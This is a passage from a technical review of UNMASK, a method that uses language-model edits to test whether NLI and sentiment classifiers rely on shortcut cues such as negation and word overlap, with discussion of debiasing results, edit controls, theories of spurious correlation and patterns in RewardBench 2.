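The rule with the highest odds ratio failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. The general point is right, but this rule is a poor example. Its average drop on BERT was 7.4 points, almost the same as for the confirmed negation rule. It failed because there were only 27 edited pairs, and the researchers calculate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they saw.

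The difference between the models is better evidence, because both received the same edited pairs. For the three rules confirmed only on BERT, RoBERTa's probability fell by less than 3 points, and the confidence intervals for the drop included zero in every run. Yet RoBERTa's probability did change when edits removed negation words in general. RoBERTa apparently relies on some negation cues, but either not on these particular combinations or too weakly to detect with 47 to 78 pairs.

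The researchers also tried the method on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, where it found cues such as "excellent" and "terrible". They could test eight rules on IMDB and five on SST-2, and the edits confirmed none. BERT's probability changed by an average of 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. They had expected this, since the task is to judge sentiment and these words express it. But a classifier that merely counted positive and negative words might give the same result, because an edited review that is still positive presumably still contains other positive words.

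### What the repair shows about the cause

The largest improvement on HANS came from a method based on a product of experts, which combines BERT during training with a small model that is given only the cues. Because the small model already classifies the cue-aligned pairs correctly, BERT improves the combined prediction most by learning what the cues cannot predict. The method also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

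The repaired BERT still answers "entailment" on most of the non-entailments that target the two narrower heuristics. Its accuracy rose from 1% to 19% on the subsequence items and from 5% to 35% on the constituent items. On the lexical overlap items it rose from 10% to 55%, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 18.5 points.

Much of the gain on HANS evidently does not require identifying word overlap, so the gain does not confirm that the method found the right cues. In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers applied a simpler product of experts, without the extra weights, to ten single-word cues. Such cues cannot represent word overlap, which depends on both sentences, but accuracy on HANS rose to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% when the same method used the ten rules. The single-word result comes from one run, so the exact difference is uncertain.

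Another repair method retrains only BERT's last layer on data in which each cue is equally common with every label. It reduced the effect of the edits by 62%, more than the product of experts did (52%), but brought no useful gain on HANS. Making a model less sensitive to edits of ordinary MNLI pairs therefore does not ensure better answers on sentences where the cue suggests the wrong label.

### What else an edit changes

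Editing out a suspected cue shows that the classifier relies on it only if the edit changes nothing else that matters to the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava told GPT-4o to make small changes and not to introduce any of the other known patterns. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 98 had removed the cue correctly. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot keep every other property of the text the same.

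Removing word overlap is especially disruptive. Under the first rule in the table, the edited sentences can share at most two words, and the premise must still entail the hypothesis. The edited pair will often depend on paraphrase, which makes the entailment harder to recognise and could explain part of the 15-point drop.

The paper's example of an edit shows a different problem. The original hypothesis denies that Hindu or Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because "no one knows" how to build it. The edited hypothesis says they "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The program accepts this edit because the list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot". The sentence is still negated, so the edit tests reliance on particular words rather than on negation.

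Even a perfect edit needs a baseline for comparison, because models also react to harmless rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead, so the first figure alone is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. They recommend paraphrasing each text with about the same share of words changed, and testing whether the targeted edit has a larger effect. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests from an earlier medical study remained significant, but they still found a clear gender bias in a task about predicting people's occupations from short biographies.

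*UNMASK* reports no such control, which would be particularly useful there because the edited pairs come from MNLI's training data. BERT had already trained on that data five times, and it may be more confident on the exact wording it trained on than on any new version. The film reviews partly address this concern, because they also came from training data and rewriting them hardly changed BERT's probabilities. But NLI may be more sensitive to wording, since changing one word can alter the relation between two sentences. A better control would paraphrase the same MNLI pairs and leave the negation words in.

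Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a different correction for reward models. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a response, it nearly always corrected typos as well. Comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with that of cleaner text. They therefore have the model restore the original sentiment in a second rewrite, and compare the two rewrites, which both lack typos. This gives an unbiased estimate if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the reward separately from the attribute under study. For negation, one would remove the negating word, put it back in a second rewrite, and compare the two rewrites.

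### Several cues at once, and a language model as judge

When a pair contains several known cues for the same label, GPT-4o tries to remove them together. In the temple example, a single edit removed four. The drop in probability is the joint effect of the whole edit, which Ravuru and Srivastava describe as an upper limit on what each cue contributes. This weakens the case for preferring the edits to the screen. If "all" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis disappear together, the edit cannot show which of them mattered. Deleting only "all" would separate the effects of the two rules.

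The paper does report separate removal on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Removing interjections together with other cues lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 24 points in one run, but removing only the interjections had no significant effect ($p = 0.068$). The other nine cues passed the separate test as well. For MNLI, the paper gives only joint results.

UNMASK relies on Qwen3-32B to judge whether the correct answer stayed the same after an edit. On NLI pairs chosen because people disagreed about them, the model's label matched the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time. In the more relevant human check of accepted edits, 45 of 50 NLI edits had kept the original label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely".

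Five errors in 50 could matter because the measured effects are small. Suppose one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a classifier correctly lowers its probability for "contradiction" by 80 points on those pairs. The average drop would be 8 points even if the classifier never used the cue, about the drop measured for negation words. This calculation is pessimistic, since the borderline cases probably caused smaller changes. For three of the rules, RoBERTa's results also count against label errors as the explanation, because those edits barely affected its predictions, and a good classifier's predictions should have shifted if many labels had changed.

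*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts, uses a stricter procedure. Two language models compare the original and edited texts in random order, without being told which is which. The researchers keep an edit only if both models judge that the intended feature changed, the label-relevant content did not, and the text is still fluent. They also make placebo edits that replace neutral words with synonyms.

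### Cues that belong to the task

Even if the edits were perfect and BERT still reacted to the removal of "not", that would not show that BERT should ignore the word. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish cues that are irrelevant to the answer from cues that are necessary but not sufficient. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because replacing it leaves the sentiment unchanged. "Not" is a cue of the second kind. If a premise describes something growing and the hypothesis says that it "will not grow", one cannot know the label without reading "not".

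They define two probabilities for a feature value $x_i$ and a label $y$. Here $Y(\cdot)$ is the correct label after someone sets the feature as stated.

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example that has neither would produce the label. Both are averages over contexts. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that its PS is low. Negation words and word overlap have a low PS but a high PN, while irrelevant cues are low on both.

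Their experiments show why models should not be made completely independent of necessary cues. They trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs with high word overlap, balanced so that overlap did not predict the label. It then did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, probably because these require different knowledge. When they repeated this with an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy was similar with and without the marks. Removing information about overlap from the model's internal representation also lowered its accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments, but removing information about the exclamation marks did not.

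*UNMASK* avoids part of this problem by rewriting the rest of the pair so that it keeps its label. A good classifier should then give both versions the same answer, even if "not" was essential in the first. But the edits only remove cues from pairs that already have the cue's label, so they show that the cue supports a correct answer, not that it would be enough to produce a wrong one. To test that, one could add "not" to neutral pairs while keeping them neutral, and see whether the classifier switches to "contradiction". The screen looks for this pattern in existing pairs, but doesn't control for other differences between them.

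Challenge sets that change the label while keeping a cue fixed also introduce new features. Joshi and colleagues found that BERT got 12.9% of the HANS non-entailments right, but 82.5% of the MNLI non-entailments in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. They attribute the difference partly to constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives. The 80% threshold may also matter, because it includes pairs whose hypothesis has a word missing from the premise, and Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT does much better on those than on pairs with complete overlap.

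*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to produce a version of a text for each value of a cue, then averages the classifier's predictions over those versions. For a biography, this could mean one version with a man and one with a woman. Averaging makes sense only if the cue is irrelevant to the task, as gender should be when predicting someone's occupation. Averaging over versions with and without "not" would discard information that the task requires.

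### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the much stricter position that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. This applies even to "amazing" in a film review. The word usually goes with praise, but it can also appear in sarcasm or after a negation, so a competent reader would not decide from it alone.

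They also explain why such correlations are hard to avoid. Suppose a word should occur equally often with two labels, but the people writing the examples discard a share $r$ of those that combine it with the second label. The first label then accounts for $1/(2-r)$ of the remaining examples with the word, which is about 56% instead of 50% when $r = 0.2$. Collecting more data in the same way makes this bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. In SNLI, they found many words with a significant bias, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to".

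Models learn these weaker biases. The researchers gave a classifier trained on SNLI one word at a time, with no other text. Its average probability for "contradiction" was 12.5 points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. They warn that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that only some correlations between words and labels are harmful. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive sentiment. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If negated and plain sentences are perfectly balanced, neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself,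 though changing either one can reverse it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task as well as statistics.

A second reply is that balancing single words does not remove every shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. One could also balance pairs of words and longer combinations, but balancing all of them would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that default assumptions are often useful, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations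 in Machine Learning* (2024) similarly notes that a correlation can be stable and useful without being causal. The tide and the brightness of the night both vary with the phase of the moon, so one helps to predict the other.

The most useful distinction for interpreting edits is Eisenstein's, between how often a word occurs with a label and what happens when someone changes the word. By Gardner and colleagues' definition, "excellent" in a review is as spurious as an exclamation mark in an NLI pair. Ravuru and Srivastava treat sentiment words as part of the task, but describe negation and overlap as logically independent of the relation between two sentences. Joshi and colleagues' examples show that the claim of independence is too strong. A classifier should use "not" together with the rest of the pair, rather than let that word alone decide the answer.

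### Patterns in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. They analysed its six subsets separately, looking for patterns that are associated with either kind of response.

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
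| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Preferred | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

In the sixth subset, which tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. Some patterns in the other subsets are clearly accidents of topic. In Ties, for example, responses that name a Harry Potter house are preferred more often. Others may reflect the task itself, since a polite refusal is often the right response to a harmful request.

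The researchers say that these results recover known biases of reward models, but they did not test any reward model. They did not screen a model's errors or edit a response to see whether its score changed. The results describe the benchmark, and a reward model trained on other data may have learned none of these patterns, or even the opposite ones. A model that prefers long responses would be at a disadvantage on Focus, where long responses tend to be rejected. To find out whether length causes its errors there, one would have to shorten the rejected responses without otherwise changing their quality, and score them again.
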